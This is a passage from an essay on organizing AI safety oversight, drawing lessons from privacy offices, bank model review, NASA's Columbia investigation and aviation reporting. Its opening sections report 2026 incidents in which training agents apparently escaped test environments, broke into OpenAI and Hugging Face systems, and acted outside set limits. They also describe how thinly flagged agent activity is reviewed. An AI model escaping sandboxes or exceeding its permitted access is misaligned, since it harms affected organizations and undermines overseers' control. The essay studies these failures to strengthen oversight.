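OpenAI's July 2026 incident was of this kind. Agents that the company was training and testing escaped their test environments and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized activity in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

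For about two months, people at OpenAI had seen signs of the problem without recognizing it. A stronger veto over launches would not have helped, because there was no launch to block. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident, and it believes they would have. If so, the company had weaker safeguards in this respect on its own experiments than on its customers' use of the models.

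OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run and test in which models could use tools. That was a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it required the company to know where the risk was before monitoring.

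Monitoring worked better in another case that year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods, which a limited number of staff were using under supervision. The model repeatedly acted outside its set limits in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the model and its monitoring, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

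OpenAI concludes from this that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that limited, closely watched use is a good way to find what the tests miss. This is right in principle, and it is an advantage of internal deployment over a public launch. A company can also use this argument to justify deploying a model internally before it is confident that the model is safe. Whether that is wise depends on how much damage the model could do before someone withdraws it.

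### What the companies have changed

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next. It held back its largest planned run until August 28. It also isolated experiments more strictly from the internet and from one another, and required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools and models above a certain capability. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

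The new rules also give some employees the power to stop work. The Safety Advisory Group has no such power over launches, which the chief executive can approve even when the group is unsure. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

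This is the strongest formal gate in OpenAI's published rules, but it covers only what the monitors can recognize. A product manager facing a deadline may also argue that an alarm is false. OpenAI hasn't published how many pauses there have been or how many were justified.

The frameworks are beginning to cover this earlier stage too. OpenAI's framework already applied to agents used only inside the company if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems, and it allowed for reviews during development. Models rated Critical need adequate safeguards even while the company is still building them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that might greatly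 speed up AI research. After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found first three and then four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, apparently without anyone at Anthropic noticing at the time.

California requires large AI developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployment, and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own rules. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with this law. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". For internal deployment, the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

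Human review may also be too slow for the amount of work. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research collected the companies' own figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of their activity a week, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Software filters and summarizes the flagged records first, so a person will see an unfamiliar kind of failure only if the software passes it on.

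The researchers also expect companies to hand more of the decisions to AI. People still decide whether to start a costly training run or launch a model, but waiting for their approval slows a process in which AI does most of the work. If a company lets agents approve these steps, the authority to stop a release will no longer belong to a person. This forecast comes from an organization that worries about loss of control, and the companies have not announced plans to let agents approve launches.

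### Dissent and outside checks

Every formal power in these frameworks depends on information from staff. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

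The public record doesn't show what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company that builds models capable of serious cyberattacks needs rules about sensitive information, but the dismissals' effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who can't tell exactly why the three were dismissed may decide to say less, both to outsiders and to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report a suspected violation, but employees have to believe that reporting is safe.

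In an outside check published the same month, "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

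That last judgment matters most for a company's decision-makers, because even a Responsible Scaling Officer with an absolute veto would approve a model based on a wrongly reassuring report. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside evaluators are now getting closer access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give them permanent access like an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces the first placements, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They will independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This gives evaluators the main advantage of the embedded model without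 making them answer to a product manager.

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcomed the promises but thought they fell short of the bank supervision Amodei had compared them to. A bank doesn't pay its supervisor, who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders and finally freeze a product. In October 2026, they could not find a frontier company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

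## What do privacy offices, banks and NASA show?

Banks, power companies and space agencies had to decide where to put their risk specialists long before responsible AI teams existed. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes three arrangements from ten years of research and argues that a company should choose among them based on the kind of risk it faces.

At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, a board of independent engineers from outside a project challenges its design and risk estimates. The board meets only once or twice a year, because most of the risk comes from laws of nature, which don't change during the project. It also decides how much time and money the project must hold in reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked even on Earth might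 need 50% to 75%. JPL has postponed or canceled projects that couldn't meet their reserve requirements. Responsible AI staff often hear that there is no time to fix a problem before launch, whereas JPL sets aside time for problems before it knows what they will be.

Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, uses facilitators. Its technology and markets are stable, but risks can build up slowly from seemingly unrelated decisions in different departments, and no single group knows enough to judge them all. A small central team therefore runs dozens of workshops a year. Employees of all ranks vote anonymously on how likely and how damaging each risk is, and how well the company controls it. They then discuss the results and name someone to deal with each major risk. Hydro One directs much of its capital budget to projects that reduce risk, so a manager who admits to a danger may get money to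 fix it. According to Kaplan and Mikes, managers therefore learn to stop hiding risks. They could also learn to exaggerate them, but technical experts check their claims.

JP Morgan Private Bank embedded its risk managers in 2007, because a single deal or market movement can change a bank's risks overnight. They work beside the portfolio managers and ask how a proposed trade would affect the whole portfolio in a crisis. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, described portfolio managers who proposed three trades without realizing that all three added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, they hadn't intended this and were willing to redesign the trades. He was catching the simplest kind of unreported risk, one that the people responsible had not noticed.

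These risk managers report both to the business and to an independent central department. Even so, Kaplan and Mikes think the chief danger of embedding is that risk managers "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them. They say the senior risk officer and the chief executive should prevent this, but don't measure how often it happens.

The theory is plausible but has had little testing. For example, nobody moved JPL's experts into its project teams to see whether they would catch fewer problems. In *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Mikes and Kaplan (2015) base a later version of the theory on more than 250 interviews with senior risk officers, and acknowledge that academic studies of company-wide risk management have been inconclusive.

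Kaplan and Mikes also recommend these arrangements only for risks that a company accepts to make a profit. For internal failures that bring no benefit, such as bribery, they prefer rules and audits. The career-break penalty in the hiring example seems to be one of these failures, since the company gains nothing from it. But somebody would have to think of career breaks before the company could write a rule against penalizing them.

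### Two accounts of privacy offices

Privacy may be the closest precedent, because privacy staff often work on the same products as responsible AI staff. In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that few of the seven American companies he studied paid privacy any attention. Bamberger and Mulligan found a very different situation in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had named as leaders. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* gives the number of companies as nine. The project later grew to almost a hundred interviews in five countries.

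The most successful privacy officers had access to the chief executive and the board. They also relied on people in the business units, some of them full-time privacy specialists who could raise a problem while a product was still in development. Some unit privacy officers reported both to their unit's executives and to the chief privacy officer, much like the risk managers at JP Morgan. IAPP's *Operationalizing Privacy* reports that companies were most likely to embed staff this way if their privacy officers were powerful enough to influence strategy. Embedded staff may gain knowledge but lose independence, and these companies seem to have limited that loss by giving them a strong ally at headquarters.

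In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger report that privacy officers in US federal agencies found that too much independence kept them away from the work. One said, "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent." The researchers concluded that a company needs a senior person to argue about strategy and trusted insiders to handle everyday design.

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) asked whether any of this reached the people who design products. In 2016 and 2017 he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and other technologists, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. Several engineers had never met a privacy specialist at work. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, one of them in a five-minute video. In-house lawyers said they were available but waited for designers to come to them, an arrangement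 with the usual weaknesses of the consultancy model.

Former Google employees described something closer to a weak gatekeeper. Google meant its privacy specialists to work with design teams, but these employees said the specialists often acted as a separate department that cleared products at the end. One recalled a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." The reviewers mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack the product. A secure product can still collect far more about its users than they expect, and a reviewer who asks only about hacking will miss that risk even with full access to the design.

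The two studies could disagree because they covered different periods, different firms or different levels of the same firms. The difference in periods is the least convincing explanation. Privacy offices would have had to decline between the two studies, but Waldman's *Industry Unbound* describes technology companies hiring thousands of privacy professionals. The former Google employees' accounts also go back to 2010, before Bamberger and Mulligan published their first results.

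Differences between firms probably explain part of it. Bamberger and Mulligan began with acknowledged leaders, whereas many of Waldman's interviewees came from start-ups and technology companies that depended on personal data. Waldman also found exceptions. At a large financial services firm, every design team included a "risk and security" representative and a manager who connected the engineers with other departments. At one large technology company whose executives took privacy seriously, staff were willing to delay or cancel products that fell short of its standards.

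The difference in the interviewees' seniority is probably the most important. A chief privacy officer knows what the company has told its embedded specialists to do, but an engineer knows whether any of them ever came. Seniority can't be the whole explanation, because Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same firms as the privacy officers. The best test would have been to follow a particular product and compare what the privacy officer and the product's engineers said about it, but neither study did this. An AI company could easily make a similar comparison by asking engineers when they last spoke to someone from the responsible AI team and checking their answers against its organization chart.

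Laws also seem to affect what privacy staff do. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), privacy management was strongest in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended to focus on compliance paperwork. The researchers thought ambiguity left room for privacy officers to use their judgment. With so few countries, it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between them.

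### "Effective challenge" in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, asking banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who could find a model's flaws and get them corrected. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally not have built the model or have a stake in its approval. They need the technical knowledge to judge it, and enough authority and support from senior managers to get it changed.

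A company with two of these qualities but not the third can still miss a risk or fail to act on it. The data scientist in the hiring example is competent enough to find the career-break penalty, but she isn't independent of the product team. A senior lawyer from another department might have the independence and influence but not understand her chart. A visiting professor might be independent and understand the chart, but couldn't delay the launch.

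On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge from people with expertise, independence, standing and influence, and it describes model inventories as common practice. But it mainly targets banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also says supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

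The agencies also don't prescribe a structure. They write that the quality of a model's validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organizes its risk department, which leaves room for embedded reviewers who can stay objective. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. They can use it sooner for an urgent business need if they take extra precautions, though most product managers would probably say their launch meets that condition.

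The guidance covers conventional AI models, such as one that scores loan applications, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems. For now, the best-known American standard for challenging a model does not cover a bank's chatbot, although the agencies still expect the bank to choose suitable controls.

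A bank can follow regulators' guidance and still miss a serious flaw. Kaplan and Mikes had praised JPMorgan Chase for coming through the financial crisis well. Harvard Business Review later added an editors' note to *Managing Risks* (2012), saying that the bank had since revealed significant trading losses at one of its units. That unit, the Chief Investment Office, lost about $6 billion.

JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 took effect, the bank's model reviewers had approved a new way of calculating how much the unit might lose. The new method cut the estimate by about half. The reviewers knew that staff were copying figures between spreadsheets by hand and asked the unit to automate the process, but they did not make sure that it did. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which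 made the market look less volatile than it was. The reviewers came from outside the unit and had access to the model, but they did not catch the error.

### Safety staff and the loss of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam.

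Everyone at NASA who needed to know about falling foam already knew. The board found that tanks had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers had begun to treat foam as a maintenance problem instead of a threat to the crew. Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still have been about a 32% chance of losing no shuttle to foam in the 112 flights before Columbia's last.

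Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch and asked three times for better pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little. Their organization depended on the shuttle program for money and could not do detailed analyses of its own, so they could either approve the program's conclusions or argue against people who had more data.

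NASA had already tried to fix this after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. A presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but 17 years later the Columbia board found that it still had no direct control over the shuttle program's safety staff, which is a clear case of decoupling.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or cost. The authority would own the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also analyze hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Deciding what counts as an anomaly is especially important for risks that a product team thinks are minor. The shuttle program had seen foam fall for years and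 classified it as tolerable. Under the board's plan, the independent authority would have made that judgment instead.

NASA set up an engineering and safety center in 2003 that could run its own tests. In 2005 it made the chief engineer the independent technical authority, and it later created separate authorities for engineering, safety and health across its programs. In June 2006, before the second flight after the accident, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because the tank could still shed dangerous foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight returned safely. They had not contested his decision further because the astronauts could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

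The two officials therefore had no absolute veto, but they made the agency's head take personal responsibility for a risk everyone could see. Safety staff had achieved nothing like this during Columbia's last flight.

The safety record after the accident is weaker evidence. All 22 remaining shuttle flights landed safely, but NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit. Even if shuttles had continued to fail at their earlier rate of two in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

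### What carries over to AI

The case for giving safety staff their own budget and means of testing applies well to responsible AI teams. Columbia's safety staff had neither, and a responsible AI team that relies on a product group for money and test results would be in a similar position. JPMorgan's reviewers show that independence isn't enough if nobody checks the calculations. An AI company could also let outsiders decide which anomalies matter, as the board proposed. The data scientist would then have to log the odd pattern in her chart even if she thought it was minor, and someone outside the hiring group would decide whether to investigate.

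That would be harder with AI products, because there are many more anomalies and launches. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years. If a product team changes its model every two weeks, a review board that meets twice a year, like some of JPL's, will miss about 13 versions between meetings. By Kaplan and Mikes's reasoning, such a product needs someone close by, as a trading desk does. A company training one very large model over many months looks more like JPL, except that it can't use well-understood laws of nature to decide what to test.

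AI harms can also be much harder to see. A bank can compare the losses its model predicted with the losses it suffered, and nobody could overlook the destruction of a space shuttle. Rejected applicants may never complain, so the company could keep penalizing career breaks for years without anything forcing it to reconsider how it reviews products. A safety specialist embedded at a bank can show a trader how much money a trade might lose, but one in a product group may have to argue about a harm that nobody has agreed how to measure.

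Outside inspection is weaker too. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's models before anything goes wrong, and the Columbia board could question NASA's staff and read its records. In privacy work, Waldman found that employees of companies under strict regulatory orders could describe much more specifically how they built privacy into their products. Orders that brought only a fine or one or two new hires seemed to do less, and former Google engineers thought the company's privacy structures were weak even though it was under a Federal Trade Commission order.

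Few AI products face an inspector with comparable powers, so their internal reviewers have less outside support when they object. Some may also lose internal support. Spencer Stuart's *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* reports that some organizations are scaling back their traditional privacy departments, which could weaken the AI checks that companies have added to privacy reviews.

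## How can a safety team find risks nobody reports?

The career-break penalty in the hiring example would leave traces even if the data scientist never mentioned it. The model runs on the company's servers, its rankings are in the logs, and some rejected applicants may complain. A responsible AI team could start from these traces instead of waiting for the hiring group to report the problem. The table lists six ways to do so, and its last column is inferred from what each team model usually allows.

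| Method | Access it needs | Authority it needs | Which models can supply both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of every AI model in use | Cloud accounts, purchase records, company computers | To make product teams register | Gatekeeper; embedded staff for their own group |
| Harm measures in the testing platform | The platform's code and results | The platform owners' consent, and a binding threshold if results are to stop a launch | Any for measuring; gatekeeper for a threshold |
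| Direct access to logs and systems | Records and a working copy of the product | Access that a product team can't withdraw | Gatekeeper, if its rules say so; embedded staff only while their managers allow it |
| Spot checks | The register and a working copy | To pick a product without its team's consent | Gatekeeper |
| Monitoring of complaints | Support tickets, appeals, outside reports | To get a live product changed | Gatekeeper, if its power continues after launch |
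| Confidential reporting line | Employees' own accounts | To investigate and to protect the person reporting | Gatekeeper; a consultancy can listen but may be unable to investigate |

### Finding the models

A register lists each model's purpose, owner and data. If product teams fill it in, it will omit whatever they forget or prefer not to mention, so somebody has to compare it with other records. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that scans a company's cloud account for models without developers having to declare them. In one test, it found a custom model in use that had no registered owner, risk rating or record of its training. The model's name began with "acme", so this was probably a demonstration account, and a single find doesn't show how many models the scan would miss.

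The scan also flagged a reference to the "latest" version of an outside model. The supplier could replace that model without any change to the register. People interviewed about critical infrastructure for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) shared this worry, and one complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want." According to the study, AI features inside already approved software can also escape assessment, so a register should list features and versions as well as products.

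AI agents that employees install on their own computers are harder to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that organizations tend to underestimate how many unapproved systems they have. Windows' records of which programs have run can reveal an agent, but detection would be more reliable if agents identified themselves. An employee who wanted to hide one could presumably choose an agent that didn't.

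### Measures and logs

Once the team knows a model exists, it needs evidence of how the model behaves. If the company's testing platform measures harm automatically, engineers who compare two versions for accuracy will also see, for example, how each one ranks women. Advisers can persuade the platform's owners to add such a measure, as some interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues did. The measure then reaches product teams that would never have asked for help.

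A standard metric can also reassure a team when it measures the wrong thing. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners altered their systems to fit the metrics in a fairness toolkit, even where those metrics didn't apply.

Direct access to logs lets a team look for harms that nobody chose to measure. There is good evidence from hospitals that searching records finds more harm than waiting for reports. Classen and colleagues (2011), in the journal *Health Affairs*, compared ways of detecting harm from medical care in 795 patient records at three American hospitals. Voluntary staff reports had captured four cases. Reviewers found 354 by searching the records for clues, such as a drug given to reverse an overdose, and then reading further. Doctors know from long experience which clues to look for, but a responsible AI team may have to invent its own. For the hiring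 tool, a clue might be a group of well-qualified applicants whom the model always ranks near the bottom. The team would also have to satisfy the privacy office, because the logs contain people's job applications.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), an August letter from state attorneys general, says OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face only after the victim had detected it and told the FBI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI developers, alleges that companies were then reported to be investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other events in which their models had acted without human intervention. The plaintiffs haven't proved this, but one would expect a sharp rise when companies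 start searching records they hadn't examined before.

### Spot checks

A company can't examine every product closely, but it can examine a few that no team submitted for review. Suppose it has 200 models in use, ten of which have a serious unreported flaw, and reviewers can check 20 models a quarter. If they choose at random and never overlook a flaw, they will find one flawed model a quarter on average.

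Reviewers can find more flaws by concentrating on products that look dangerous. If the company rates 50 models as high-risk and six of the ten flaws are among them, 20 checks in that group will find 2.4 flaws on average. But the reviewers would never find the other four, which could include the career-break penalty if the hiring group had described its tool as "productivity software for recruiters" and received a low rating. With 15 checks in the high-risk group and five elsewhere, the reviewers would find about 1.9 flaws a quarter. The five checks would seldom find anything, but over several years they would show whether the risk ratings were wrong.

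Reviewers need the right to choose a product to review without its team's agreement and to test the version customers use. An advisory team doesn't have this right. Embedded staff can check products in their own group, but their managers may prefer them to look elsewhere.

### Complaints after launch

Users and other outsiders sometimes notice what a company has missed, as they did with Twitter's cropping tool. Complaints take little effort to collect, but they arrive only after somebody has been harmed. They also come mostly from customers, and the applicants whom the hiring tool rejects aren't customers. These applicants probably don't know that a model ranked them, and can't compare their rankings with anyone else's.

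The company could let applicants request a review through a link in each rejection email, and send these requests to the responsible AI team as well as customer support. It could also repeat its harm measurements every month on real applications, which doesn't require anyone to complain. Either way, somebody must have the authority to change or switch off a product that is already making money. Neither an adviser nor a gatekeeper whose power ends at launch has that authority.

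### AI tools that look for risks

Meta's automated reviews relied on a product team's answers to a questionnaire. An AI tool could also read the designs, code and test results for every change, which no human team could manage. Its usefulness would depend on how many risks it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

Suppose a tool flags 80% of launches that have a serious unreported risk and 5% of those that don't. If 20 of a company's 1,000 launches have such a risk, the tool will flag 16 of them and 49 others, so about a quarter of its alarms will be real. Reviewers could probably check all 65. But if the company runs the same tool on 1,000 code changes, two of them dangerous, only about 3% of the alarms will be real, and reviewers may start to ignore them. The tool would also miss four of the 20 risky launches, and reviewers might check those less carefully because it hadn't flagged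 them.

In a study accepted for a 2026 conference, Nahar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate fictional stories about harm from AI systems, and a researcher independently rated 30 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a story was surprising but only 0.48 on whether the harm was severe. In every disagreement over severity, the model had called an ordinary story severe. This suggests a tendency towards false alarms, though 30 stories are a small sample, GPT-4o is now an old model, and rating a story is easier than finding a flaw in a product.

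AI developers have a harder task when they monitor their own agents. At Anthropic, people were reading only a tiny fraction of the records its monitors flagged, so a risk could be detected and still go unexamined.

### An experiment with surprising stories

AI can also help people on a product team recognize risks for themselves. In their field study, Nahar and colleagues had seen data scientists ignore templates and coaching, so they tested whether stories would work better. They built a system that uses a product description to write short stories about harm the product could cause. The system identifies people whom developers tend to overlook, avoids familiar plots, adds concrete detail and selects the two most severe stories. In one story, software that schedules elevator repairs puts off fixing the accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, and the elevator then traps the employee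 who depends on it. For the hiring tool, the system might write about a nurse who applies for work after a year of cancer treatment.

People who dislike responsible AI work seldom volunteer for studies of it, so the researchers advertised theirs as a study about evaluating machine-learning models. They received 291 responses and tried to screen out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Of the 29 practitioners whose results they analyzed, five were still champions of responsible AI.

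Each participant first looked for possible harms in their own project without any stories, using part of Microsoft's impact assessment form. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant either two ordinary stories, which GPT-4o had written from a simple request, or two of the surprising ones. With these stories, participants worked on a different part of the form. The table gives the averages per person.

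| | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories of harm found with stories | 0.54 | 1.88 |

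People who read the surprising stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read the ordinary ones, and found about 4.5 times as many new categories of harm. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for experience, awareness of responsible AI and the order of the tasks. One participant, who worked on code generation, had called the risk of harm to society in that field "very low" and listed nothing on the first task. After reading the stories, they accepted that a model could work less well on code written by people who don't use English. Some readers of the ordinary stories skimmed them, and one asked to copy and paste a story as an answer. The champions engaged with the task whichever stories they saw.

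The experiment shows that a story can get an uninterested person to think about harm for longer. It is weaker evidence that stories help people find real risks. Nahar and colleagues counted categories without testing whether the participants' systems would cause the harms, and some of the new categories may have come from the stories themselves. Every participant did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second result, although this applied to both groups. A researcher was present while participants thought aloud, which may have made them more thorough than they would be at work.

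Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six who had read surprising stories described changes in their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a definite change. The answers are encouraging, but people who had acted on the stories were probably more likely to reply.

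Finding more harms also may not change a product. Nahar and colleagues point out that companies often reward fast releases, while their stories roughly tripled the time people spent on a task. A data scientist who notices the career-break penalty might not report it because she thinks it is minor or fears her manager's reaction. If she does report it, the head of hiring products could still refuse to delay the launch. Some participants found stories far-fetched, and the researchers expect people to grow numb to dramatic ones. They recommend pairing each story with concrete "what now?" options. For the hiring tool, that might mean naming the person who can approve new training data and giving the hiring group a week to get it.

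Any of the three models could use such stories. Advisers would reach only the product teams that agreed to take part, while a gatekeeper could include the stories in a form that teams must complete. Nobody has tested whether the stories work as well on people who are required to read them.

### What protects people who speak up?

A confidential reporting line lets an employee bypass her manager, but confidentiality is hard to keep when only three people have seen the evidence. Regular, unannounced spot checks can help because they let reviewers examine a product, such as a hiring tool, without revealing that anyone reported it.

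Employees also have some legal protection. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers of the most powerful models must give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks internally. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates and tell its board about reports and responses every quarter. SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report such risks. All employees are protected when they report a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

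SB 53 leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too. However, legislators removed contractors from the bill. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for red teaming, so some of the people most likely to find a danger have the least protection. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law, although an employee can also sue for damages.

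SB 53 would be little use to the data scientist, because the career-break penalty is not a catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting something illegal, so it would not protect her if she thought the penalty was unfair but legal. It covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Reviewers under the gatekeeper model would probably count as such colleagues, but an adviser who can only make suggestions might not.

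By late 2026, little public evidence showed how employees were using SB 53. The law exempts their reports from public records requests, and the attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to begin publishing annual summaries, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In an early public allegation, an outside watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

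One lawsuit may show how well the older law works. According to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and lost his job in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. He sued in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, including discriminatory bias. These are allegations, and the dismissal came before SB 53 took effect. Even if he wins, other engineers may notice that he lost his job and had to sue.

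### Does inspection make people less open?

The main objection to these methods is that colleagues may stop confiding in a team that inspects them. Some evidence supports this. The organizers of Google's ethics workshops kept them voluntary because they expected mandatory attendance to make people defensive, and staff at the company with more than 50 business units were more open when researchers presented an assessment as a chance to learn. A company would be better off without inspection if it led colleagues to withhold more information than it uncovered.

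Aviation suggests that people can be inspected and still report problems openly. American pilots work under a regulator that can suspend their licenses, and many airlines analyze recorder data from ordinary flights. Yet pilots, controllers and others have voluntarily filed more than two million reports with the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA, not the regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. Similar limits apply to using recorder data to punish pilots.

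The safety scholar Sidney Dekker recounts in *Just Culture* (2007) that Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001, a new law made it an offense not to report incidents, but promised those who reported confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. Many of these may have concerned minor events, and because the law changed several things at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. But making reporting compulsory clearly didn't stop controllers from reporting when the law also protected them.

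An AI company could copy part of this by promising that a flaw reported before a release review will not count against anyone's performance, and that hiding one will. The product team would still have a reason to hide flaws from reviewers who can block a launch, because it would lose the weeks needed to fix them. The company would therefore also have to move the deadline or pay for extra help. Pilots have another reason to be honest, because an unreported hazard could hurt them too, whereas a product manager is unlikely to be among the applicants the hiring tool rejects.

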